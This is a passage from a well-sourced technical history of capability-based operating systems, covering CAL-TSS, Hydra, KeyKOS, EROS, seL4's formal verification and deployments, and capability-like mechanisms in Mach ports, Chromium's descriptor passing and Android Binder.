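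The single-level store would not have been safe without references that programs cannot forge, and IBM has kept these through every change of hardware. In user code, however, IBM stopped storing authority in the reference. That decision is weak evidence of whether customers would have accepted capabilities they could revoke, because IBM never offered them any.

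## Hydra, KeyKOS and EROS

IBM protected the System/38's pointers with tagged memory. Other designers kept capabilities in tables controlled by the kernel, so that their systems could run on ordinary computers. Their kernels had to do in software what the Plessey and Intel machines did in hardware, and had to store capabilities on disk without letting programs forge them.

### CAL-TSS

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, met both problems early, when it built CAL-TSS, a time-sharing system for the Control Data 6400, between 1968 and 1971. Lampson and Sturgis (1976) report in *Reflections on an Operating System Design* that they had estimated the hardware could serve 200 people doing simple interactive work, but the system supported about 15. Funding ended in November 1971 because, after three years, CAL-TSS was not efficient or usable enough for the university's computer centre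 to put it into service.

Lampson and Sturgis blame CAL-TSS's problems on the many untested ideas in its design, which the group had no time to implement a second or third time, and on inexperienced management, which sometimes continued after finding major flaws. They also admit that they confused a kernel with an operating system, and so drastically underestimated the work needed to make the system usable by ordinary programmers.

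They do not blame capabilities, which they call very successful except for the difficulty of putting them on disk. The machine's fast memory was too small for everything its users owned, so objects had to move to disk and back. The kernel managed objects only in fast memory and left the disk to code outside it. That code could save and restore a file, because a file is just bits. To restore a C-list, it would have had to turn bits into capabilities, and a kernel that allowed this would have allowed forgery. The group therefore kept C-lists, processes and several other kinds of object in fast memory permanently. These objects took up more room than expected, and a shortage of fast memory limited the system to 15 users.

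Kernel calls were also slow, at about 250 microseconds each. A program that read a disk file at full speed spent about half its time on calls for signalling between processes and copying small blocks. But the kernel was reliable. The system crashed 18 times in its last three months, and the kernel could have caused at most four of those crashes.

### Hydra

Carnegie-Mellon University developed Hydra in the 1970s for C.mmp, a machine that connected up to 16 PDP-11 minicomputers to a shared memory. According to Levy's chapter *The Hydra System*, the designers wanted users to be able to write their own file systems and schedulers without changing the kernel. They made every resource an object with a type, some data and a list of capabilities, called a C-list. Cohen and Jefferson, in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, explain that in many other systems only running programs had C-lists.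 In Hydra, a user could define a new type of directory whose objects stored file names as data and the capabilities for those files in the C-list.

Users of a directory should be able to look up files in it without being able to overwrite its contents. The procedures that maintain the directory, however, need full access. Hydra reconciled these requirements with rights amplification, which gives a procedure more rights over an object than its caller has. Levy's example is a program that sends a message to a port, where another program will collect it:

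1. The program calls the "send" procedure and passes it capabilities for the port and the message. The program's capability for the port does not allow it to alter the port's data.
2. The kernel creates a "local name space", an object whose C-list determines what the procedure can reach during this call. It copies the procedure's own capabilities into the list.
3. The procedure has reserved a position in the list for the port with an "amplification template", which specifies a type, the rights that the caller must have and the rights that the procedure will receive. The kernel checks the caller's capability against the template and stores a copy with the new rights.
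4. The procedure uses the new rights to record the message in the port's data.

The caller's own capability does not change. Only somebody with a capability for the port type itself can create an amplification template for ports, so other programmers cannot write procedures that amplify rights in this way.

Callers could protect themselves by withholding certain special rights that amplification could not restore. For instance, a caller could stop a procedure from keeping a capability after the call ended. The caller could also confine the procedure so that it could modify only objects the caller had passed to it for that purpose. Levy points out that some procedures could not work under these restrictions, and that callers often found it hard to predict the effect of withholding a right.

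The PDP-11 had no hardware support for Hydra's protection mechanisms, so moving from one protection domain to another took more than 35 milliseconds, over a hundred times as long as a procedure call on Intel's early 432 prototypes. Levy thinks this delay discouraged the use of small domains, which Hydra's designers had intended.

Hydra solved the disk problem that had defeated CAL-TSS. Its kernel moved objects to disk itself and converted their capabilities between memory and disk formats. But measurements showed that over 98 per cent of objects never reached disk before they were destroyed. The median object had only 46 bytes of data and six capabilities, so the kernel's records for each one were large in proportion.

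Levy reports that Hydra's designers thought they had probably made object protection too flexible. Usually only a type's own procedures touched an object's data, and Levy suggests that giving those procedures all rights automatically would have been simpler. He thinks Hydra's greatest shortcoming was perhaps that programmers at Carnegie-Mellon did not adopt it as their preferred system. Lampson and Sturgis thought that they had made a mistake about kernels and that Hydra's developers had repeated it. The university dismantled C.mmp in March 1980.

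### KeyKOS

Tymshare, the company whose compiler overwrote its billing file, began developing KeyKOS in 1975. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, explains that the company wanted to isolate customers who did not trust one another, bill them accurately and serve them around the clock. KeyKOS began running production applications on an IBM 4341 in January 1983.

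KeyKOS calls capabilities "keys". The system stores everything in pages, which contain 4,096 bytes of data, and nodes, which contain 16 keys. A program runs in a domain, roughly equivalent to a process, with its own memory and 16 slots for keys. It can affect anything outside its memory only by sending a message through a key. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) lists what a domain does not get automatically, including a terminal, a directory and a scheduling priority. A program even needs a key to a "space bank" to obtain pages and nodes, and a key to a "meter" to use the processor.

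A message can carry data and up to four keys. When one domain calls another, the kernel adds a single-use "resume key" for sending the reply. The called domain receives no authority from the caller except the keys in the message.

*Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) reports that a call between domains took about 200 instructions on IBM's System/370. Bomberger and colleagues later reported 90. On a computer that executes a million instructions a second, 200 instructions take a fifth of a millisecond, so small domains were far more practical than on Hydra.

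### The factory

Suppose that a company has a secret algorithm and a customer has secret data. The customer wants to run the algorithm on the data, but the company will not reveal its code and the customer fears that the program will send the data back to the company. KeyKOS handles this with a "factory", an object that creates domains running a particular program:

1. The company creates a factory and installs its program, along with any keys the program will need. It gives the customer a key to the factory, which does not allow the customer to read the code.
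2. The customer passes that key to a factory of their own, which asks whether the company's factory is safe. The check covers the keys that the new domain would start with, and ignores the code.
3. If the check finds no key through which data could escape, the customer has the factory create the domain, using storage from the customer's own space bank.
4. The customer sends the data to the new domain, which has no key for passing it to the company.

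A key that might let data out is called a "hole". For example, a program with a key to the company's space bank could obtain storage belonging to the company and copy the customer's data into it. A customer may accept a particular hole, but then has to trust the code it leads to.

The program may still need to read tables that the company maintains. An ordinary read-only key would be unsafe, because the program could use it to fetch another key that permits writing. KeyKOS therefore has "sense keys", which weaken every key fetched through them. A program that starts with a sense key can read an entire tree of nodes and pages but cannot change any of it.

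This is a stronger basis for confinement than inspecting the program, because the customer does not need to understand or even see the code. The customer still has to trust the kernel and the supporting programs, including the factory system, which came to about 50,000 lines of code in 1986. The check also does not cover covert channels, in which a program signals through side effects such as timing. For example, a program could measure how long a shared page took to load to work out whether another program had recently used it. Rajunas and colleagues thought giving programs an artificial clock would close these channels, but no available product offered one.

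They also wanted administrators to be able to find out who could reach an object, which was probably IBM's concern with authorised pointers too. They proposed a security administrator program with a database of the connections between objects. In 1986 the database was a prototype and the program did not exist.

### Recovering from a power failure

KeyKOS saves the state of the whole computer every few minutes, including running programs and files. It can do this because the kernel keeps all essential information in pages and nodes and can rebuild the rest.

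To take a checkpoint, the kernel briefly suspends all domains and finds the pages that have changed. It then lets the domains continue while it writes those pages to a special area of the disk. Once the checkpoint is complete, the kernel gradually copies the pages to their permanent locations and uses a second area for the next checkpoint.

Suppose a program is updating a file that spans two pages. The kernel takes a checkpoint after the program has changed the first page. The program then changes the second, and shortly afterwards the power fails. On most systems, the file could end up half updated. When KeyKOS restarts, it restores both the file and the program to their state at the checkpoint. The program resumes at the instruction it had reached and changes the second page again, without detecting the interruption.

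Key Logic, the company that took over KeyKOS, demonstrated the system's recovery from power failure at the UniForum trade show in 1990. Its staff unplugged a Unix system running on KeyKOS whenever visitors asked. Within 30 seconds of the power returning, the system was working again with the same windows on the screen. Bomberger and colleagues also report that several IBM 4341s ran for more than three years, through power failures, without any interruption that programs could detect.

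Published descriptions of KeyKOS give two estimates of what a power failure destroys: typically the last few seconds of typing, or possibly the last few minutes of work. With checkpoints several minutes apart, users should expect the larger loss. A bank that had already confirmed a payment could not accept losing the record of it. KeyKOS therefore let a program save a particular page immediately, though no commercial application was using this feature in 1986. IBM similarly had to give database programmers some control over when the System/38 wrote to disk.

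Checkpoints also avoided the problem that CAL-TSS had with C-lists. The kernel moved keys between memory and disk, so no other program had to rebuild a key from bits.

### Unix on KeyKOS

In July 1990 Key Logic began building KeyNIX, a version of Unix that ran on KeyKOS. One developer wrote it in six months. Bomberger and colleagues compared KeyNIX with an existing Unix that was based on Carnegie-Mellon's Mach 2.5 kernel and ran on the same computer.

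| Operation | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Get the process's identifying number | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second |
| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
| Create and end a process | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| Start a new program in a process | 151 per second | 12 per second |
| Send data through a pipe and back | 0.588 MB per second | 1.05 MB per second |
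| Write and read a 1 MB file ten times | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

KeyNIX opened files slowly because its developer had made each file's record a separate domain, so looking up a name took four domain switches at each step. Bomberger and colleagues concluded that this division was too fine and proposed a single domain for the records of a whole file system. Pipes were slow because they used extra domains to queue messages, which were needed because a KeyKOS domain waiting for a reply could not accept anything else.

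The disk result owes little to capabilities, because KeyKOS left disk writes to its paging and checkpoint system rather than making them directly whenever a program wrote to a file. The comparison was limited and came from the company selling KeyKOS. It does show that a pure capability system could run Unix at a usable speed, and that the slowest operations had specific causes a developer could fix.

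### Who used KeyKOS

McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984, and Key Logic was formed the next year to continue developing KeyKOS. In 1988 Key Logic started rewriting the kernel in C, got it running on a new machine after ten staff-months, and then put the project aside until July 1990. The paper by Bomberger and colleagues, written after nine years of production use, gives Hardy's email address at another company for enquiries, so Key Logic may no longer have been actively selling the system.

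In *Questions about KeyKOS*, a mailing-list discussion that Arndt Schnabel started in 2019, Bill Frantz, one of the original developers, described how customers used the system. He said it ran only custom-built applications, each on its own real or virtual machine, so the meters for charging users saw little use. If he remembers correctly, KeyKOS was never used for the purpose that had justified building it, which was to let customers who distrusted one another share a computer. Mark Miller, who knew the system well but had never used it, recalled in the same discussion that the Omron workstation version saw little use and that there was also a version for Sun computers.

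### EROS, CapROS and Coyotos

Jonathan Shapiro, a co-author of the paper on KeyKOS's kernel, later led development of EROS, which brought the KeyKOS design to PC processors. In 1999 Shapiro, Jonathan Smith and David Farber published small benchmarks in which basic operations such as message passing generally took about as long on EROS as similar ones did on Linux. This was evidence against the belief that capabilities and checkpoints had to be slow. But benchmarks of single operations do not measure how whole applications perform, and Shapiro said in the discussion that Schnabel started that the KeyKOS family never had enough applications for a sensible comparison.

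He also described two faults that made EROS applications hard to write. Programs in languages such as C constantly pass references between procedures and save them on a stack, but an EROS program had only 16 slots for capabilities and had to call the kernel to store any others. This was slow and led to mistakes. Shapiro's next system, Coyotos, let programs keep capabilities in special pages within their ordinary address space.

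The other fault was that a domain sending a message had to wait until the recipient was ready for it. Shapiro gives the example of a user typing Control-S to stop a terminal's output. The domain that reads the keyboard has to tell the domain that writes to the screen to stop, but if the screen domain is busy, the keyboard domain gets stuck waiting. Coyotos added notifications that could interrupt a busy program. Shapiro was recalling this years later, but KeyNIX's slow pipes are contemporary evidence of the same fault.

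Charles Landau, another of KeyKOS's developers, maintained CapROS, an open-source system very similar to KeyKOS. In February 2020 he wrote that the only real hardware it could run on was no longer available. The family had more effect through its ideas, which influenced later kernels, including seL4. Shapiro said in 2019 that seL4 had shipped in billions of devices, but other participants in the discussion pointed out that those devices ran a related kernel instead.

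### Why so few people used these systems

Poor performance helps to explain what happened to CAL-TSS and Hydra. Their slow calls are well documented, and inefficiency was one reason Berkeley's computer centre never put CAL-TSS into service. Poor performance is a weaker explanation for what happened to KeyKOS and EROS, which passed messages quickly and outperformed conventional systems in some tests.

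The whole family of systems lacked applications, a problem Lampson and Sturgis identified in 1976, before most of these systems existed. KeyNIX worked around it by running many existing Unix programs, although the prototype had no networking. These programs gained KeyKOS's recovery from power failures, but they still opened files by name, so their programmers had no reason to learn about keys.

Persistence may have discouraged some developers. Bomberger and colleagues admit that a single-level store requires programmers to fundamentally change how they think. A KeyKOS program runs until somebody deliberately destroys it, so restarting the computer does not clear a fault in the program's saved state. However, Key Logic made persistence the main feature of its trade-show demonstration, and the documented difficulties with storing capabilities come from the earlier systems.

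Lack of funding clearly ended CAL-TSS. The timing suggests that the sale of Tymshare hurt KeyKOS, because it came only a year after the system entered production and separated the developers from the time-sharing business they had designed it for. Frantz's account makes the sale less convincing as the main cause. If every application had its own machine, customers were already isolated from each other and had less need for an operating system that could isolate them on a shared machine.

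## seL4, the formally verified kernel

seL4 is a capability-based microkernel that drew on the earlier systems KeyKOS and EROS. A microkernel contains only the code that must run with the processor's full privileges. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside seL4 as ordinary processes (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). The kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while KeyKOS customers had to trust about 50,000. In 2009 its developers at Trustworthy Systems, a research group now at UNSW Sydney, finished a mathematical proof that its C code does what its specification requires. Heiser helped to create seL4, and most of the published evidence about it comes from its developers and the foundation that supports it.

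### Memory, capabilities and messages

seL4 keeps capabilities in kernel tables called CNodes. A slot in one CNode can hold a capability for another, so a process can have a whole tree of tables, known as its capability space. The process refers to a capability by a number, and the kernel uses successive parts of the number to choose a slot at each level. This gives programs far more room than the 16 slots of EROS, but Reusch, Hille and colleagues (2026), in *seL4*, a university lecture, point out that programmers have to estimate how many slots they will need and add or remove tables themselves.

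Programmers also have to manage the kernel's memory. When the machine starts, the kernel keeps a fixed amount for itself and gives the first user process capabilities for the rest, called "untyped" memory. A process that holds untyped memory can have the kernel "retype" some of it into an object, such as a page table, a CNode or the record that describes a thread. The kernel never allocates memory on its own, so it cannot run out. A process that creates too many objects uses up only its own share, whereas on CAL-TSS kernel objects filled the system's fast memory.

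A process can derive a new capability from one it holds, with the same or fewer rights, and pass it on. The kernel links each derived capability to its source, so the holder of the original can revoke every capability derived from it, including those held by other processes. IBM's authorised pointers had no such revocation mechanism. Revoking the original capability for an object also turns its memory back into untyped memory. Revocation can take a long time if there are many copies, so the kernel deletes them in small steps and handles waiting interrupts between steps. Some copies still work until it finishes.

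Processes communicate through objects called endpoints. A message can carry capabilities as well as a little data, although the receiver has only one slot for an incoming capability. A server can give each client an endpoint capability with a different "badge", a number that the client cannot change, and use the badge to tell which client sent a message.

Heiser writes that seL4 is not prone to confused deputy attacks because it has no ambient authority. That is true of the kernel's own interface, but a file server on seL4 that opened files by name, using its own access to the disk, would have to use the client's badge to check whether that client may open each file. Otherwise a client could trick the server into opening a file the client has no right to use, as happened with the Tymshare compiler.

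### A driver with three resources

Suppose an engineer needs a driver that reads text from a serial port and passes it to a logging program. The first user process sets up the driver as follows:

1. It retypes untyped memory into a thread record, page tables and a CNode for the driver. It also creates an endpoint for messages to the logger and a notification, an object that the kernel can signal when an interrupt arrives.
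2. It maps the driver's code and data into the page tables, along with the page of addresses that controls the serial port.
3. It puts capabilities in the driver's CNode for handling the port's interrupt, waiting on the notification and sending to the endpoint.
4. It starts the driver's thread.

When a character arrives, the kernel signals the notification. The driver wakes up, reads the character from the device's registers, acknowledges the interrupt and sends the character to the logger.

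An attacker who took over this driver could falsify or stop the log. The attacker could not read the disk or use the network, because the driver has no capability for either, and could not create new objects, because it has no untyped memory. In Linux, most drivers run inside the kernel, so the same attack could give the attacker control of the whole machine.

The hardware can undermine this isolation. On some processors, writing to a read-only device register can halt the system. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore tells developers to verify the driver for such a device or to put a verified component between the driver and the registers. Network cards and many other devices also read and write memory directly, so a bad driver could make one overwrite the kernel. Some machines have an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the proofs do not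 yet cover its use.

### What the proofs establish

The 2009 proof is a proof of functional correctness. The developers wrote an abstract specification of the kernel in formal logic and a more detailed, executable one derived from a prototype written in Haskell. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, they showed that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the executable one allows. Buffer overflows and crashes in the C code are therefore impossible as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware are correct (Klein 2009).

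According to Heiser, the proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and needed 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. He argues that this is no more than the cost of conventional high-assurance software, but that it is justified only for a highly reusable program. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so the developers had a strong reason to keep the kernel small. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines, and experts have to update them when the code changes.

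A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad. The developers therefore proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, meaning that a program can neither change data nor learn information without authorisation. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists conditions for both guarantees. Whoever sets up the system must not give isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of threads that the kernel schedules as separate security domains, and the proof does not cover leaks through timing. KeyKOS's confinement did not cover them either.

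The developers also removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, by using automatic tools to check that the machine code behaves as the proof assumes the C code does. Coverage in October 2026 varied by processor:

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Armv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | Yes | No | No | No |
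| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements and with Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which lists the machine-code proofs. Each "yes" applies to particular build settings, often on one named board. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

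None of these proofs covers a kernel running on several processor cores. seL4 can run that way by using a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time, but a poster listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) reports that the lock can make critical operations take around 50 per cent longer. The researchers propose running a separate kernel on each core instead.

A recent extended version of seL4 also lets a designer limit a driver's processor time to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10, so that the driver cannot delay a safety-critical task. By July 2026 Proofcraft had proved this version's C code correct on RISC-V and was still working on the proof for 64-bit Arm.

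### Seventeen years of use

The seL4 Foundation states that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. That is good evidence that the proof tools work, but a mistake in the specification would not count as such a defect. The Foundation also acknowledges small defects in every kind of code the proofs don't cover.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault that let a program crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors, even in verified configurations. The program had to map a page of memory, remove the page table that contained the mapping, and then request cache maintenance on the page. The proof had assumed that cache maintenance was harmless. The Foundation rated the fault critical, and it affected every earlier version of seL4 for these processors.

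Capabilities limited which programs could exploit the flaw. A program needed authority to map and unmap page tables, which the two main toolkits for building seL4 systems, CAmkES and Microkit, do not give their components. In a system built with either, the driver in the example above could not have caused the crash. For the next release, the developers audited the unproved code in verified configurations, and the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the problems they fixed.

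### Deployments

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the best-known trial of seL4 in its HACMS programme. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, report that the developers and their partners rebuilt the software of autonomous aircraft and land vehicles that had been easy to compromise, and that the new versions resisted professional penetration testers. In the paper's example of such a system, Linux runs in a contained component with the camera and Wi-Fi drivers, while encryption and the radio link run in separate components. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to "steal this drone", and according to Heiser nobody compromised the seL4-based system. The penetration tests are better evidence because they compared the same vehicles before and after they were rebuilt.

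Heiser and colleagues also mention a communication device approved for defence use up to the classification "secret". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began examining seL4 in 2016 and has spent the last few years working on products and systems based on it, but it does not name them in its abstract for the 2026 summit. The civilian products Heiser names include MEP's SureVoice system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and NIO's electric cars. NIO first used seL4 in the ONVO L60 in 2024 and has since added it to updated versions of other models. It has built its own operating system, SkyOS, around the kernel.

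Other projects are at an earlier stage. The industrial company ABB has evaluated seL4 for equipment that protects electricity and transport systems, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built a satellite operating system on it.

None of these sources gives a count of devices running seL4. Shapiro's figure of billions is for another kernel in the L4 family, which dates from the mid-1990s, and that kernel did not have seL4's proofs. According to a seL4 Foundation announcement, Apple employs an engineer who works on "L4 microkernels", but this does not show that Apple ships seL4.

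### Proof or capabilities?

Adopters mostly give proof and isolation as their reasons for choosing seL4. The NCSC says in its abstract that its interest began with the kernel's "formal security guarantees". Neutrality, a company building a cloud platform on seL4, advertises mathematical proof that customers' workloads are isolated. ABB wanted to run safety-critical and ordinary software on the same hardware without one disturbing the other.

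Isolation alone does not require capabilities. More than 275 million cars use QNX, a commercial microkernel system that, according to Heiser, relies on access control lists. QNX has no proof like seL4's, however. Capabilities contribute to that proof because they let the developers track exactly which process can pass information to which, and Heiser calls them a critical enabler of the confidentiality result. An adopter that chooses seL4 for its proofs therefore depends on capabilities, even if it did not choose seL4 for them.

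Proof has not always helped with certification. June Andronick of Proofcraft reports that an earlier draft of the European Union's cybersecurity standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. The maker of a verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. The drafters have accepted the three additions she proposed, but the standard is not yet final.

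### Making seL4 usable

Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it has no file system, network software or device drivers. Even a system of two processes, one calling the other, contains about 50 kernel objects. He writes that designing a good system on seL4 takes rare expertise, and that most successful deployments involved either seL4's creators or companies that had hired several UNSW graduates. seL4 has the same shortage of applications that held back KeyKOS and EROS, and the shortage is worse because the kernel leaves even more to its users.

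CAmkES, an earlier toolkit from seL4's developers, lets an engineer describe a system as components and the connections between them. It then works out which capabilities each component needs and generates code to distribute them when the machine starts. Microkit is a newer toolkit, also for systems whose structure is fixed in advance. A developer at UNSW writes that combining modules into a large Microkit system becomes very hard, and offers another tool, Acacia, to generate the system description.

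LionsOS, also from UNSW, adds drivers, storage and networking on top of Microkit. Its designers keep each module small by writing it for one use. A second-year student wrote its driver for a particular Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. If a device has no LionsOS driver, the system can run the Linux driver in a virtual machine, but this is slower and unsuitable for safety-critical devices. LionsOS runs the seL4 Foundation's website, and Heiser considers usability largely solved. That seems premature, since in November 2025 Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025) described a LionsOS firewall as a proof of concept with very limited functionality.

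### Capabilities fixed at build time

In CAmkES, Microkit and LionsOS, the engineer decides which components may communicate before the system runs. Heiser sees it as an advantage that designers do not have to deal with capabilities explicitly. This fixed arrangement suits a car or an aircraft radio, because the set of programs rarely changes and an inspector can check every connection in advance. But seL4's most widely promoted tools therefore use little of what the kernel offers. Components do not normally create objects, delegate authority or revoke it while they run, and their programmers do not need to learn how.

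Systems that change as they run are harder to build. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW found that a poorly designed memory manager adds significant overhead to allocation on seL4, because it performs capability operations every time a program requests memory. His solution does most of that work in advance. Zhu is also developing Carrels, which extends LionsOS with containers that an operator can start, remove or move between machines. He reports low overhead, but the results are preliminary.

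Sculpt OS, a general-purpose system from the company Genode, is another test of whether seL4 suits changing workloads. Heiser listed it in March 2026 among the operating systems available for seL4. In October, Phoronix's *Sculpt OS 26.10 Released* reported that Genode had moved Sculpt to its own microkernel, which Genode said solved long-standing problems with processor scheduling and kernel memory management. Genode had supported several other kernels and did not single out seL4, so those problems may not apply to seL4.

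## Mach ports, descriptor passing and Android Binder

Most phones and many personal computers rely on capabilities, usually under other names. Programs on iPhones and Macs communicate through Mach ports, and programs on Android through Binder. Apple's systems and Android also let processes pass each other Unix file descriptors. Apple (2026) announced in January that more than 2.5 billion of its devices were in active use, across all its products. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019, updated December 2020) gives the same figure for Android devices active each month. All of these systems are hybrids, because their programs also get a great deal of authority from names and identities.

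### Mach ports

Mach came from Carnegie-Mellon, which also built Hydra. According to Apple's *Mach Overview*, the Mac's kernel is based on Mach 3.0, which could run as a microkernel. Apple instead linked Mach with the other parts of the kernel in a single address space, mainly for speed. Ports therefore control communication between programs, but do not protect the parts of the kernel from each other.

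A port is a queue of messages that the kernel maintains. A program can use it only with a port right, and Darling's *Mach ports*, from a project that runs Mac software on Linux, describes three kinds:

- A send right lets a program add messages to the queue.
- A send-once right lets it add a single message.
- A receive right lets it take messages off the queue. Each port has only one receive right in the whole system.

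GNU's *Major Concepts*, from the manual for another version of Mach, calls this communication "capability-based". Each program refers to its rights by handles, and can share a right by putting it in a message. If the program with the receive right gives it up, the port is destroyed. As GNU explains, the send rights then become "dead names", placeholders that stop the kernel from reusing their numbers too soon. A service can therefore cut off all of a port's clients at once, but needs a separate port for each client to cut them off individually.

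To read the clipboard, a Mac program starts with a send right to a name server in launchd, the first process to run on Apple's systems. It sends the name of the clipboard service, and launchd returns a send right for that service. The program then sends the service its request and a send-once right to a port of its own, which the service uses to reply. KeyKOS's resume keys had the same purpose. Most programmers never handle port rights directly, because Apple's XPC library does it for them. A service can also check the sender's identity, which the kernel can attach to a message. Apple's Seatbelt sandbox can restrict the names that a program may look up.

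The kernel also uses ports to give programs access to its own services, according to Apple's manual page *mach_msg.html*. One such port controls a task, Mach's term for a process's memory, threads and port rights. A program with a send right to another program's task port can read and change its memory, control its threads and take its port rights, so it can do anything the other program can do. A debugger needs this much power, but few other programs do. The usual way to get a task port is to give the kernel the target's process number, which is valid across the whole machine. The kernel then grants or refuses this very powerful capability through an ordinary check of the caller's identity and privileges.

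### Passing file descriptors

A Unix process can send a file descriptor to another process over a local socket in a control message of type SCM_RIGHTS. The kernel adds an entry for the same open file to the receiver's descriptor table. The receiver can then read the file even if it could not have opened the file by name, because Unix checks the file's permissions only when a process opens it.

Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, relies on this. It displays web pages in "renderer" processes, which a malicious page might take over, so its sandbox stops them from opening files. Matt Denton of Google described how they get files on Linux in *How does chromium renderer access filesystem on linux?* (2023), a mailing-list discussion that Lixin Jiang started. Suppose that a renderer needs a spelling dictionary:

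1. The renderer asks the browser process for the dictionary through Mojo, Chromium's system for sending messages between processes.
2. The browser process, which has the user's ordinary authority, opens the file.
3. It sends the descriptor to the renderer over a Unix socket.
4. The kernel adds the descriptor to the renderer's table, probably under a different number, and the renderer reads the dictionary.

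Denton said Chromium has to work this way because seccomp-bpf, the Linux filter it uses to block system calls, cannot filter by file path. The renderer's programmers therefore have to ask for each file explicitly.

Chromium uses another method for its "utility" processes, which often run third-party code. Some of this code comes in precompiled libraries, such as libpulse for audio, which Chromium's developers cannot change to use Mojo. Chromium intercepts such a library's `open()` calls and forwards them to a separate "broker process". The library runs unmodified, but it still opens files by name, so the broker must check each name to avoid becoming a confused deputy.

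A process can also pass a descriptor for the recipient to reply on. Chromium's *sandbox ipc* documentation describes a group of requests for which all renderers share one socket. For each request, the renderer creates a new pair of connected sockets, sends one end with the request and waits at the other for the answer. The end it sends resembles Mach's send-once right, except that it can carry more than one message.

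The code that answers these requests, Chromium's *sandbox_ipc_linux.cc* (2014), deliberately crashes rather than send a descriptor for a directory. According to a comment in the code, a sandboxed process could combine such a descriptor with "..", the parent directory, to reach the rest of the file system. An ordinary directory descriptor can therefore convey far more authority than the sender intended. Capsicum addresses this problem and also adds finer rights to descriptors. Linux also has no general way to revoke a descriptor after another process has received it.

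### Binder

Binder lets a program call a function on an object in another process as if the object were local. Dianne Hackborn, an Android engineer, explained its design to Linux kernel developers in 2009, after one of them questioned whether such a general mechanism belonged in a driver. She said many of the ideas came from BeOS and Palm's Cobalt, but Android's developers had completely rewritten the code.

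The caller uses a proxy, a local stand-in for the object. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Binder overview*, the proxy packs identifiers for the object and the function into a message with copies of the arguments. Binder's kernel driver finds the process that hosts the object, copies the message into its memory and gives it to a thread there. The thread calls the function, and the result returns through the driver.

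The arguments can include references to other objects. A pointer to an object in one process would be meaningless in another, so the driver translates it as the message passes through. Synacktiv's *Binder transactions in the bowels of the Linux Kernel* describes this translation, which also covers file descriptors. As on Hydra, the kernel tracks the references each process has received.

Hackborn gives the on-screen keyboard as an example of delegation. When a user taps a text field, the app gives Android's Input Method Manager a reference to an object that accepts text. The manager passes the reference to the keyboard, which runs in another process. The keyboard can then enter text in that app directly, but the reference gives it no access to any other app.

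Android also uses references as proof of origin. The activity manager, which starts and stops apps, creates a "token" object for each app and gives it to both the app and the window manager. The app presents its token whenever it adds a window. The window manager can then reliably identify that app's windows if the activity manager sends a request to hide them, because no app can forge another's token.

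Binder preserves an object's identity however many processes it passes through. *binder re-implementation*, a post on a Linux Foundation mailing list, objects that this requires extra kernel lookups and complicated reference counting. Passing file descriptors is simpler because the receiver gets a new descriptor each time. But Android benefits from the extra bookkeeping because it often kills apps to free memory. Hackborn explains that a service can have Binder notify it when a client's process dies, so that the window manager, for instance, can remove the client's windows.

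### A request for the phone's location

Hackborn described Android's security as a combination of Binder capabilities and permissions based on user IDs. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that ransomware on a conventional desktop system can encrypt the user's files without breaking any system rules, because it runs with the user's ID. Android instead gives each app its own user ID, which partly answers Miller and colleagues' objection that access control lists distinguish only between user accounts.

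AOSP Books' *Location Services*, an unofficial guide to Android's source code, traces what happens when an app asks for regular location updates. The table separates the parts that depend on a reference from those that depend on identity.

| Step | Role of the reference | Role of identity |
|---|---|---|
| The app looks up the location service by name | The app receives a reference to the service | Android's policy determines which services this kind of process may find |
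| The app calls the service and passes it a "listener" object | The driver uses the reference to find the service, and gives the service a reference to the listener | The driver attaches the app's user ID |
| The service checks the app's permission | None | The service looks up whether this user ID may have a precise location, an approximate one or none |
| The service checks special options, such as low-power mode | None | Some options require further permissions |
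| The phone obtains a new position | None | The service obscures the position if the app has only the approximate permission |
| The service sends the position to the app | The service calls the listener through its reference | None at this step |

Most of these functions require one of the two location permissions, according to the official documentation, Android Developers' *LocationManager*. AOSP Books adds that an app with only the approximate permission gets updates at most once every ten minutes, so that it cannot work out its exact position from small changes. Older source code published by the e Foundation, which maintains a variant of Android, has another permission check just before the service returns the last known position.

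The reference to the location service therefore gives an app little authority by itself. If the app passed it to a second app, the service would check the second app's user ID, just as the System/38 checked a colleague's profile when a clerk passed on an unauthorised pointer. The listener works more like a capability, because the service needs it to send positions to the app. An app that asks for a single position also gets back an object that it can use to cancel that request.

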